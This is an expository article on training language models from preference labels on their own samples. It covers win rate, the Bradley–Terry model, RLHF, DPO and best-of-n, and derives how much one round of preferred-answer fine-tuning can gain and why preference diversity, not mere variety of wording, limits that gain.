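# How far a language model can improve from its own preference-annotated samples, and why diversity in preference matters

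## How a model is trained on its own preferred answers

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. The second stage, post-training, trains the model to answer questions. It usually combines imitation of good example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics.

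In preference training, someone compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Nobody has to write an ideal answer or explain what would make an answer good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Commonly, both answers come from the model being trained, so it learns from labels on its own output.

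### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model reads the prompt, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (32,000 for the LLaMa models), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, and repeating the prompt will often produce a different answer. Training changes how probable each answer is. The starting model is the distribution before that training.

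An appendix of *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) contains an example small enough to work through by hand, with one prompt and three possible answers. Answer A is much better than B or C, but the starting model gives it with probability only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C.

### Where a preference label comes from

Zhang and Ranganath divide preference data collection into four draws: a prompt, a first answer, a second answer, and a label marking which answer won. Whoever collects the data chooses the source of the prompts and the models that supply the answers. The label depends on the judge, which may be a person, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), or another language model. The two answers can come from different models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) mixed summaries from their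 current model with summaries from its earlier version, from other baselines, and from the people who wrote the posts. In the simpler case, which matters most for self-improvement, the starting model supplies both answers.

Judges disagree with one another, even when they are screened and instructed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors prepared in this way agreed only 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the labelers judged independently, each labeler would pick the more popular answer about 84% of the time. It therefore makes sense to describe a judge by probabilities. The preference probability is the chance that the judge prefers one given answer to another for the same prompt. In the example, A beats B with probability 0.9,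 B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability about 0.93. Subtracting from 1 gives the reverse probabilities, so B beats A with probability 0.1. An answer compared with an identical copy of itself counts as winning half the time.

### Average preference and win rate

A preference probability concerns one pair. To say how well a single answer does in general, one can average over the opponents it is likely to meet. The average preference of an answer y, written q(y), is the chance that the judge prefers y to a random answer from the same model to the same prompt. Answer A meets another A a tenth of the time, B half the time and C the rest, so

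q(A) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931 ≈ 0.872.

The same calculation for the other two answers completes the table.

| Answer | Probability under the starting model | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.069 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.407 |

An answer's average preference depends on the model as well as the judge. Suppose the judge's preferences between each pair stayed the same, but another model gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. The average preference of B would drop from 0.500 to about 0.293, because B would mostly be compared with A.

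A model's win rate against another model is the chance that the judge prefers a random answer from the first to a random answer from the second. Against the starting model, the win rate is the average of q weighted by the model's answer probabilities, since q is the chance that each answer beats a random answer from the starting model. The model with probabilities 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 has a win rate of 0.60 × 0.872 + 0.07 × 0.500 + 0.33 × 0.407, or about 0.69. The starting model, like any model, has a win rate of 0.5 against itself, because each win for one copy is a loss for the other.

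Zhang and Ranganath argue for scoring a model by win rate rather than by other measures. They require, first, that when there is one prompt and each model always gives the same answer to it, the score rises with the preference probability. Second, the score of a mixture of two models must be the same mixture of their scores, with a matching rule for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. They prove that only win rate meets both requirements, up to an order-preserving rescaling of the preference probabilities. The proof applies to scores based on preference data alone. An evaluator who also knows whether the answers are true has good reason to use that knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, measured truthfulness separately.

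A win rate also depends on which model is used for comparison. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the older model OpenAI built it from, 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The figure of 0.93 for A against C is no separate assumption. It follows from the other two under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning numerical scores into preference probabilities. The model supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that

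P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

The probability that y beats z depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. The odds of y beating z equal the exponential of that difference, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at 1.5 to 1, then A must beat C at 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.931.

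Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model relies on two strong assumptions: that a person's aims fit into one numerical score, and that this score governs the person's choices in a particular way. Real preferences may not meet these assumptions. A judge might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Even a judge with a consistent ranking may not fit the model, because the scores determine how often one answer beats another as well as which one is preferred. If one answer beats a second with probability 0.6 and the second beats a third with probability 0.7, the first must beat the third with probability of about 0.778, so the model cannot represent a judge who prefers the first to the third with probability 0.65.

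Zhang and Ranganath ran a small practical test of the Bradley–Terry assumption that every answer has its own score. On each of two public datasets, they trained a reward model, which scores each answer separately, and a pairwise judge, which reads both answers together. The labels came from a third model used in place of the annotators. On OpenAssistant, where annotators had ranked the answers to a prompt in a single order, the reward model predicted 82.8% of the labels and the pairwise judge 80.5%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which have no such ranking, the reward model predicted 81.4% and the pairwise judge 85.2%. The differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if the assumption holds better in some data than in others. Average preference and win rate do not depend on the assumption because they need only the preference probabilities, however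 those are obtained.

### Four ways to use the labels

The simplest method is preferred-answer fine-tuning. Two answers are sampled from the model, the judge picks one, and the model is trained to imitate the picked answers as if a person had written them. An answer y can be drawn first or second, and it must win to be kept, so its share of the kept answers is 2 × p(y) × q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the starting model and q(y) is its probability of winning. If the model imitates the kept answers perfectly, these shares become its new probabilities. In the example, A rises from 0.10 to about 0.17, B stays at 0.50, and C falls to about 0.33.

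Best-of-n applies more selection. The model produces n answers, and the judge keeps only the one it ranks highest. Developers can do this each time a user asks something, without any training, or they can collect the winners and fine-tune the model on them. With four draws from the example model, the chance that at least one is A is about 34%, but three of the four answers go unused.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, then have the language model generate answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per labeling session by asking labelers to rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.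 Their reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two scores represents the log odds of the preference.

Most versions of RLHF subtract a penalty from the reward. The training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. One takes the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, and averages this over answers from the new model. It is zero if nothing has changed. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model near the sort of text on which the reward model trained. The number β sets the strength of the leash. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known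 result about where the ideal solution lies: each answer's new probability is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). With β equal to 1, the example model would move to 0.54 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.16 for C. A smaller β would push it further towards A.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for that same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that if the ideal model is the starting model reweighted by reward, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the ideal and starting models, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and leaves an ordinary classification problem on labeled pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one,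 with the largest changes on the pairs that the model currently orders most wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and steadier to train than RLHF.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but it does not directly optimize win rate, as the three-answer example shows. Zhang and Ranganath compare two models that training could produce before reaching that optimum. The first is the one from above, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. The second has probabilities 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first has the better DPO loss, 0.59 against 0.64 (lower is better). Yet its win rate over the starting model is 0.693, against 0.708 for the second, and it is also slightly further from the starting model. It gives A a little more often, but it often gives C where the second model gives B. Choosing by loss alone would select the model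 with the lower win rate, which is a good reason to measure progress by win rate whatever the training method.

In their basic form, all four methods use answers that the starting model produced and a judge's verdicts on them. In the example, a model that always gave A would beat the starting model 87% of the time. But A makes up only a tenth of the judged answers, and the rest are B and C, which the judge rates about equally. How much can the model improve using only labels on its own answers?

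## How much one round of training can gain

For preferred-answer fine-tuning there is an exact answer, at least on paper. Zhang and Ranganath prove, as Theorem 5.1 of their paper, that one round takes the model's win rate over its starting self from 0.5 to

0.5 + 2 × Var(q).

Here Var(q), the model's preference diversity, is the variance of the average preference q over the starting model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The variance is the average squared distance of each answer's q from the mean. If the judge likes some of the model's answers much better than others, the variance is large and so is the gain.

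### From kept answers to a win rate

For any prompt, the mean of q over the starting model's answers is the model's win rate against itself, so it is 1/2 however good or bad the model is.

Recall that an answer y makes up a share 2 × p(y) × q(y) of the kept answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the text it trains on, and with enough examples the distribution that does best by that measure is the one the examples came from. The target of training is therefore

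new probability of y = 2 × p(y) × q(y).

These probabilities add up to 1 because the mean of q is 1/2.

The new model's win rate over the starting model is the average of q weighted by the new probabilities. Each answer contributes 2 × p(y) × q(y)², and the sum over all answers is

win rate = 2 × E[q²],

where E[q²] is the mean of q² over the starting model's answers. The square appears because q counts twice. An answer with a high q enters the training data more often, and it also wins more often when the new model gives it.

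The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so E[q²] = Var(q) + 1/4. Doubling gives 0.5 + 2 × Var(q) for this prompt, and averaging over prompts completes the proof.

Variance is never negative, so under these ideal conditions a round cannot lower the win rate. Since q has mean 1/2 on every prompt, only differences between answers to the same prompt contribute to the gain. A model that writes good recipes and bad tax advice gains nothing from that contrast. The result holds even if the judge's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model or form a consistent ranking.

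### When the gain is zero

If every answer to a prompt has the same q, that value must be 1/2, because the mean of q is 1/2. The target is then 2 × p(y) × 1/2 = p(y), which is the model that training started from. The judge still picks a winner from every pair, but the winners have the same distribution as the losers, and more labels will not change that.

One round of training gains nothing if the model always gives the same answer, or if the judge is indifferent among its answers. It also gains nothing if strong preferences cancel out. If a model gives three answers with equal probability, and each always beats one of the others and always loses to the remaining one, as in rock, paper, scissors, then every answer has q = 1/2. Each makes up a third of the winners, just as it made up a third of the samples.

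### The running example

The table applies these formulas to the three-answer example.

| Answer | Starting probability | Average preference q | Contribution to variance, p × (q − 0.5)² | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.872 | 0.01387 | 0.174 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.407 | 0.00347 | 0.326 |

The variance is about 0.0173, so the win rate after one round is about 0.535. One round therefore gains 3.5 of the 37.2 percentage points between the starting model and a model that always gives A.

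The shortfall comes from how the method uses the labels. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by 2 × q(y), and q cannot exceed 1, so no answer can more than double its probability in a round. A could not have risen above 0.20 even if it had won every comparison. For the same reason, preferred-answer fine-tuning has the least concentrated target of the methods Zhang and Ranganath plot side by side.

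The problem is worse when the best answer is rare. Suppose the judge's preferences between each pair stay the same, but the starting model gives A only 1% of the time, B 55% and C 44%. Always giving A would now win 91.0% of the time, since A would rarely be compared with another A. Yet one round of training brings the win rate to only 50.8%, because A hardly ever appears in the pairs the judge sees.

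Other methods can gain more from the same preferences. In the original example, the ideal RLHF solution with β equal to 1 has a win rate of about 68.6%. Theorem 5.1 describes the result of imitating the better of two answers, and Zhang and Ranganath give a corresponding formula for stricter filters.

### Why one round cannot pass two thirds

Zhang and Ranganath prove only that, even with the most favorable model and judge, the win rate stays below 1 when the model can give three or more answers. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only if the quantity is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. For q, half the answers would have to beat everything and the other half lose to everything. No answer can do either, if only because it is sometimes compared with an identical copy of itself.

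The true limit is much lower, and a short derivation finds it. Choose any group of answers and let s be their total probability. Add up p(y) × q(y) over the group. The sum is the chance that a first draw from the model belongs to the group and beats a second draw. Both draws belong to the group with probability s², and by symmetry the first wins half of those comparisons. The first belongs and the second does not with probability s × (1 − s), and at best the first wins all of those. The sum is therefore at most

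s²/2 + s × (1 − s) = s − s²/2.

We can compare q with a uniform variable, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its top fraction s runs from 1 − s to 1 and averages 1 − s/2, so the corresponding sum is also s − s²/2. For example, the best-liked tenth of a model's answers can have an average q of at most 0.95. q is no more spread out than the uniform variable, because both have mean 1/2 and no top fraction of q can have a larger sum than the same fraction of the uniform variable.

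This also limits the variance. Let Q(u) be the value of q at position u when the answers are ordered from most to least liked, with u running from 0 to 1. The uniform variable has the value 1 − u at the same position. Suppose two falling curves have the same total, and the running total of the first never exceeds that of the second. If both are multiplied by the same weight, and that weight falls with u, the total of the first still does not exceed that of the second. With Q(u) as the weight, the mean of Q² is at most the mean of (1 − u) × Q. With 1 − u as the weight, the mean of (1 − u) × Q is at most the mean of (1 − u)², which is 1/3. Hence E[q²] is at most 1/3, the variance is at most 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the win rate is at most 2/3.

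The counting step goes back to Landau (1953), who asked in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies* which lists of scores are possible in a round-robin tournament, where every player meets every other once. Thörnblad (2016), in *Another proof of Moon's theorem on generalised tournament score sequences*, states the condition that every group of k players must have at least k(k − 1)/2 total wins, with equality when the group includes everyone. The condition is necessary because the group's games against one another already produce that many wins. Landau also proved the harder part, that the condition is sufficient. J. W. Moon extended the theorem in 1963 to games with win probabilities in place of fixed results.

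Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, restate Moon's version in terms of spread. A list of expected scores is possible exactly when it is no more spread out than 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1, the scores in a league where the stronger team always wins. A language model's answers, unlike teams in a league, have unequal probabilities, and Thörnblad (2016), in *Tournament limits*, gives a continuous version that allows for this. Each answer gets a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. The summed score of any set of length s is then at least s²/2, and applying the same bound to losses gives the ceiling of s − s²/2.

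There is also a quicker route to two thirds, and it makes clear what a model and judge need in order to get there. Sample three answers and have the judge compare each pair once, independently. At most one of the three can beat both of the others. Any particular answer does so with probability E[q²], since it must win twice against random opponents, so 3 × E[q²] cannot exceed 1. In the remaining cases no answer beats both others, which means that the three results form a cycle. If c is the chance of a cycle, then

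win rate = (2/3) × (1 − c).

When all answers have the same q, c is 1/4 and the formula gives 0.5. In the running example, c is about 0.20. Thörnblad proves the matching fact for his continuous tournaments, where the scores are uniformly distributed only if there are no cycles.

Reaching the limit therefore requires a judge who is certain about every pair and consistent across pairs. It also requires a model with so many possible answers that two samples are almost never identical, because the judge can only pick at random between identical answers. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives a win rate of n/(n + 1) for best-of-n under exactly these conditions. With n = 2 the win rate is 2/3, so the limit is attainable. Gui and colleagues argue that the assumption about the number of answers is mild because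 a prompt has so many possible responses.

The ceiling is lower when the model can give only a few answers. Suppose it can give only two, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the judge prefers the better one with probability P. Their average preferences differ by P − 1/2 whatever p is, so the variance is p × (1 − p) × (P − 1/2)². The variance is largest when the answers are equally likely and the judge always prefers the better one, which gives a variance of 1/16 and a win rate of 62.5%. The same calculation gives a win rate of 64.8% for three equally likely answers in a strict order, and 66.5% for ten.

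An undecided judge lowers the ceiling on the win rate more than a short list of answers does. The InstructGPT labelers' rate of agreement suggested preference probabilities of roughly 0.84 and 0.16. Using these instead of 1 and 0 shrinks the largest possible spread of q by about a third and its largest possible variance by more than half. The ceiling drops from 66.7% to about 57.5%.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

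Theorem 5.1 assumes that both answers come independently from the starting model, that training reaches its target exactly, that labels are unlimited, and that the same judge measures success against the starting model. Real training departs from each assumption to some degree, but not all of these departures reduce the gain.

**Where the answers come from.** Suppose the judge compares an answer from the starting model with one from a second model, and developers keep the second model's answer only when it wins. Zhang and Ranganath's Lemma G.1 covers this case. If w is the second model's win rate over the starting model on a prompt, a model trained on the kept answers has a win rate over the starting model of

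w + Var(q) / w.

The average preference q is still measured against opponents from the starting model, but the variance is now taken over the second model's answers. If the two models are identical, w is 1/2 and the formula reduces to Theorem 5.1.

For example, if the second model is the earlier one with probabilities 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, keeping only its winning answers raises its win rate from 69.3% to 76.3%. If developers also keep the starting model's winners, the win rate is only 69.9%, because most of those answers are B or C. The lemma also shows that a model whose own answers are all equally liked can still improve by learning from another model's answers, and that this gain doesn't depend on its own preference diversity.

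Whether the two samples are independent matters even when they come from the same model. In the running example, they are identical 42% of the time, and a developer might discard those pairs to save on labeling. The remaining pairs are then no longer independent samples. In this example, that raises the win rate after one round from 53.5% to 57.9%, because it removes many Bs and Cs that "won" only against identical answers. But discarding identical pairs can also make the model worse. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and two others 5% each, and the judge prefers the common answer to either rare one 60% of the time and is indifferent between the rare ones. Without the identical pairs, the common answer makes up only 58% of the winning answers, and the trained model's win rate falls to 46.8%, which is worse than no training.

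The gain depends on how closely the trained model matches the target. A win rate is an average weighted by the model's probabilities, so errors in those probabilities change it in proportion. If training moves the probabilities only halfway from their starting values to the target, the model makes half the predicted gain. If training overshoots, so that the model gives the best answers more often than the kept data did, the gain is larger than predicted. Two thirds is therefore the limit for the target, and a model that overshoots can exceed it.

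Evidence on whether trained models achieve the predicted gains is mixed. Zhang and Ranganath's results for fine-tuning a small model, Pythia-2.8b, on preferred answers agreed with their prediction. Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, though valid in theory, used data inefficiently and brought only a marginal improvement. Their dialogue experiments used n = 8, which gives a target with a theoretical win rate of 8/9, much further from the starting model than the preferred-answer target. This may explain part of the disagreement, since training can fall further short of a more distant target.

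When the number of labels is limited, the kept answers are a random sample from the target distribution. A model that copied their frequencies exactly would have the predicted win rate on average, but the win rate in a single run could be well above or below it. In the running example, the standard deviation of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points with 100 labeled pairs, nearly half the expected gain, and about 0.5 points with 1,000 pairs.

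That calculation assumes all the pairs belong to one prompt. Developers normally spread their labels over many prompts and rely on the model to generalize from one prompt to others. Theorem 5.1 treats each prompt separately and leaves out this generalization, which could make the real gain larger or smaller.

**Who the opponent and judge are.** Suppose developers measure the trained model against some other opponent, and let q′(y) be the chance that answer y beats that opponent's answer. The same algebra gives

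new win rate = old win rate + 2 × Cov(q, q′),

where the covariance is positive if answers that do well against the starting model also tend to do well against the new opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model it cannot be negative, because the same scores decide both contests. With cyclic preferences it can. Let a model play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Paper does best against this mixture, so one round moves the probabilities to 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16, and the new model beats the old one 52% of the time. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, however, its win rate falls from 60% to 53%.

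The formula changes in the same way when one judge labels the training pairs and another measures the result against the starting model. The win rate is then 0.5 + 2 × Cov(q, q′), where q′ is now the second judge's average preferences. A second judge who sees no difference between the answers will report no gain, however large the first judge's variance. If the second judge tends to dislike what the first one likes, the covariance is negative, and training that improves the model by the first judge's standard makes it worse by the second's.

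## What diversity in preference means

Preference diversity is the variance of q over a model's answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. It depends on the judge as well as the model and the prompts, so a different judge may produce a different figure for the same answers.

In most writing about language models, "diversity" means variety of wording or content. Zhang and Ranganath call the quantity in their theorem "diversity in preference", and a model can have a lot of either kind of diversity and little of the other.

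### Four test cases

Suppose a model can write a hundred differently worded birthday greetings, and the judge favors none over the others. Each greeting's average preference q is 1/2, so the preference diversity is zero. Now suppose a model has only two replies to a question about a medicine's dose, and they differ in a single digit. If the model gives the right and wrong doses equally often and the judge always picks the right one, their average preferences are 0.75 and 0.25, and one round of preferred-answer fine-tuning reaches the two-answer ceiling of 62.5%.

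The second case is the earlier cycle of rock, paper and scissors, with each answer equally likely. The judge is certain about every pair of different answers, so a developer looking at individual comparisons would see strong preferences. But every q is 1/2, so there is nothing to gain.

In the third case, a model always gives the same excellent explanation of photosynthesis, which scores 9 on a ten-point scale, and the same poor proof of a theorem, which scores 3. The variance of the pooled scores is 9, but the variance within each prompt is zero. The judge never compares a proof with an explanation of photosynthesis, so the labels don't reflect the difference in quality, and a better proof would have to come from outside the model's own samples.

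*WavAlign* (2026), which concerns spoken dialogue models, handles this case correctly by taking the variance of the scores among several answers to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. The paper calls this "output diversity", although a spread in scores is closer to preference diversity than to variety of output. The measure still differs from the variance of q, because doubling every score quadruples the variance of the scores but doesn't change the labels given by a judge who always picks the higher score.

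In the last case, annotators have different tastes. A model gives answers A and B equally often, and half the annotators strongly prefer A while the other half strongly prefer B. The pooled labels are tied, so preference diversity is zero and training on them changes nothing. Training on only the first group's labels would raise the win rate to 62.5% by that group's standard and lower it to 37.5% by the other group's. Each group could be better off with its own model. If the first group made up 60% of annotators, one round of training on the pooled labels would raise the overall win rate to 50.5%, with the first group at 52.5% and the second at 47.5%.

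Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts and found that annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. Datasets with only a few judgements per pair can hide this disagreement, since three random annotators from an evenly divided population will all agree a quarter of the time. Even 25 judgements can't show whether the annotators form two groups with firm, opposing preferences or are each undecided, unless the same people also judge related pairs.

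### Where the variation in labels comes from

Disagreement and preference diversity both make labels vary, and a little algebra separates them. Take two random answers, y and z, to the same prompt, and record a 1 if y wins and a 0 if it loses. Both answers come from the same model, so y wins half the time and the variance of the label is always 1/4. If P is the preference probability of y over z, then

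1/4 = E[P × (1 − P)] + 2 × Var(q) + E[C²],

where C = P − 1/2 − (q(y) − q(z)), and all the averages are for one prompt.

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the pair is fixed, because annotators disagree or one annotator wavers. The second is exactly the gain from one round of preferred-answer fine-tuning. C is the part of the preference between two answers not explained by the difference in their average preferences. For any answer, C averages to zero over its opponents, so the three terms add up without overlapping.

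| Model and judge | Uncertain verdicts | Gain, 2 × Var(q) | Remainder, E[C²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred equally liked answers | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors in equal shares | 0.083 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Two answers, annotators evenly split | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| The earlier example with A, B and C | 0.215 | 0.035 | 0.0002 |
| Endless answers in a strict order | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The remainder partly reflects cycles, but it is positive even for a strict order, because a judge who is always certain gives the better answer a full win whether the two answers are close in rank or far apart.

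Preference diversity differs from preference variance, which *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as the variance of P over random pairs of answers. Preference variance is the sum of the table's last two columns. It is almost the same as the gain in the example with A, B and C, but for rock, paper and scissors it is 1/6 while the gain is zero. Since preference variance can never be smaller than the gain, a low value means that one round of preferred-answer fine-tuning can bring little improvement. A high value is weaker evidence of a large gain, because some or all of it may come from the remainder.

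### Measuring it with two opponents

The predicted win rate after one round is 2 × E[q²]. Computing q exactly would require comparing an answer with everything the model might have written, but the average of q² can be estimated by sampling. For each of many prompts, the model independently generates an answer and two opponents, and the judge compares the answer with each opponent. The answer beats both with probability q², so twice the share of answers that beat both opponents is an estimate of the win rate.

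If the model's answers are all equally liked, a quarter of them beat both opponents, and the prediction is 50%. In the example with A, B and C, the share that beats both is about 26.7%, which gives the same 53.5% as before.

Measuring preference diversity requires comparing each answer with more than one opponent, because with only one, half the answers win however diverse the preferences are. Replacing the win or loss with a probability from a reward model doesn't fix this, because the average of P² includes the remainder as well as the variance of q. If the judge gave exact probabilities for rock, paper and scissors, doubling the average of P² would predict a win rate of 83%. The true win rate is 50%, and the target of preferred-answer fine-tuning can never have a win rate above two thirds.

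Comparing each answer with ten opponents and taking the variance of the win fractions gives too high an estimate on average, because the fractions also vary by luck. With a hundred equally liked answers, ten coin-toss comparisons each produce a variance of about 0.025, which would look like a gain of five percentage points. The two-opponent method avoids this because it multiplies the results of two separate comparisons, whose luck is independent.

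This method requires many labels. In the example with A, B and C, a standard error of one percentage point requires about 7,800 sampled answers and twice as many comparisons. If the developer also compares the two opponents with each other, they can count how often the three results form a cycle and use the formula (2/3) × (1 − c), where c is the chance of a cycle. This gives the same precision with about 700 sets of three answers, or 2,100 comparisons.

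The estimate also depends on who labels the comparisons. If a different random annotator judges each one, the estimate describes the pooled preferences that a shared model would train on. If one annotator judges all the comparisons in a set, it describes the average gain from training a separate model on each person's labels. For the evenly split population, the first method predicts 50% and the second 62.5%. Running both would show the division, which the pooled labels hide.

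### Do varied answers differ in how well people like them?

A model's answers need some variety, but they can repeat a good deal before repetition alone rules out a sizeable gain. Suppose a share s of the answers are interchangeable to the judge. Three answers from that group form a cycle a quarter of the time, so in the cycle formula c is at least s³/4, and the win rate after one round is at most (2/3) × (1 − s³/4). If half the answers are interchangeable, this ceiling drops only from 66.7% to 64.6%. It drops to about 58% if 80% of the answers are interchangeable, and to about 52% if 95% are.

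Current models give similar answers when given the same prompt repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the similarity of each pair. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of combinations of model and prompt. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

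These figures exaggerate how often the ideas are the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers from the original study and found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these, so there is still evidence of some convergence. In the new study's own sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Without a matched sample of human answers, it is unclear how unusual that concentration is.

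None of this measures preference. A judge might like a river metaphor and a thief metaphor equally, or greatly prefer one river metaphor to another because it is better written. In Jiang and colleagues' data, annotators often favored different answers, but the answers' average ratings were similar. A model trained on the pooled labels would gain little from choosing among such answers.

An automated judge's scores may vary more than people's preferences do. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less well with human ratings when the answers were of similar quality, or when annotators disagreed. Part of the drop for similar answers is expected, since any correlation weakens when one of the variables hardly varies. But their concern about reward models still matters for measurement, because if a reward model gives different scores to answers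 that people like equally, an estimate based on those scores will predict a gain that people won't notice.

People can also have consistent preferences among equally correct answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable text. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset that had equal correctness ratings. Human raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a pretrained model. The researchers modeled the reward as true quality plus a weight times the text's log-probability, and estimated the weight at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. The comparison holds only correctness fixed, so some of the effect could come from clearer writing rather than familiarity.

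If the bias is real, it creates preference diversity that leads training to reduce the variety of answers. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the judge scores each only by 0.5 times the log-probability of the whole answer. The judge then picks the more common answer about 63% of the time. One round of training raises that answer's probability from 75% to 80%, and the model's win rate against its original version rises to 50.7%, even though the answers are no better.

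Studies of fine-tuning also show why variety needs its own measurement. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that training models from several families to imitate example answers narrowed the range of their output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can be either less or more varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset. Both findings can hold, because a model can lose variety and still be more varied than its target. The method in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards variety separately from preference, on the grounds that training for preference alone may concentrate a model on a few successful patterns.

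The evidence that a spread in preference helps training is more direct than the evidence that varied answers produce that spread. Guo and colleagues use two prompts to illustrate how variety relates to preference. "Are you an AI assistant?" tends to get similar answers and weak preferences, while "How to hack a computer?" can get anything from a refusal to harmful instructions. They then test preference variance itself by sampling five answers to each prompt, estimating the variance with a reward model, and training models with DPO on different halves of the prompts.

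Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the high-variance half of the UltraFeedback prompts, had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2% against a reference model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Training on a random half gave 34.9%, and the low-variance half gave 34.8%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, the figures were 32.5%, 29.1% and 28.2%. The training pairs consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, so the high-variance prompts probably also had wider gaps between those two answers. But in six further comparisons, choosing prompts by preference variance beat choosing them by the largest reward gap, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points of win rate without the length adjustment. This modest advantage suggests that the spread across all the sampled answers contains useful information beyond the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

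## Stronger ways of selecting answers

Preferred-answer fine-tuning keeps the better of two answers, so one round can at most double an answer's probability, and its target cannot have a win rate above two thirds. A developer who keeps the best of every ten answers, or who trains with reinforcement learning, can set a target well above both limits. But if the judge likes all of a model's answers equally, no selection method will raise the win rate.

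### One formula for every filter

Suppose a developer samples answers from the starting model and keeps each answer y with probability w(y). The filter might depend on a comparison with another sample, a minimum score or a limit on length. The share of y among the kept answers is

p(y) × w(y) / E[w],

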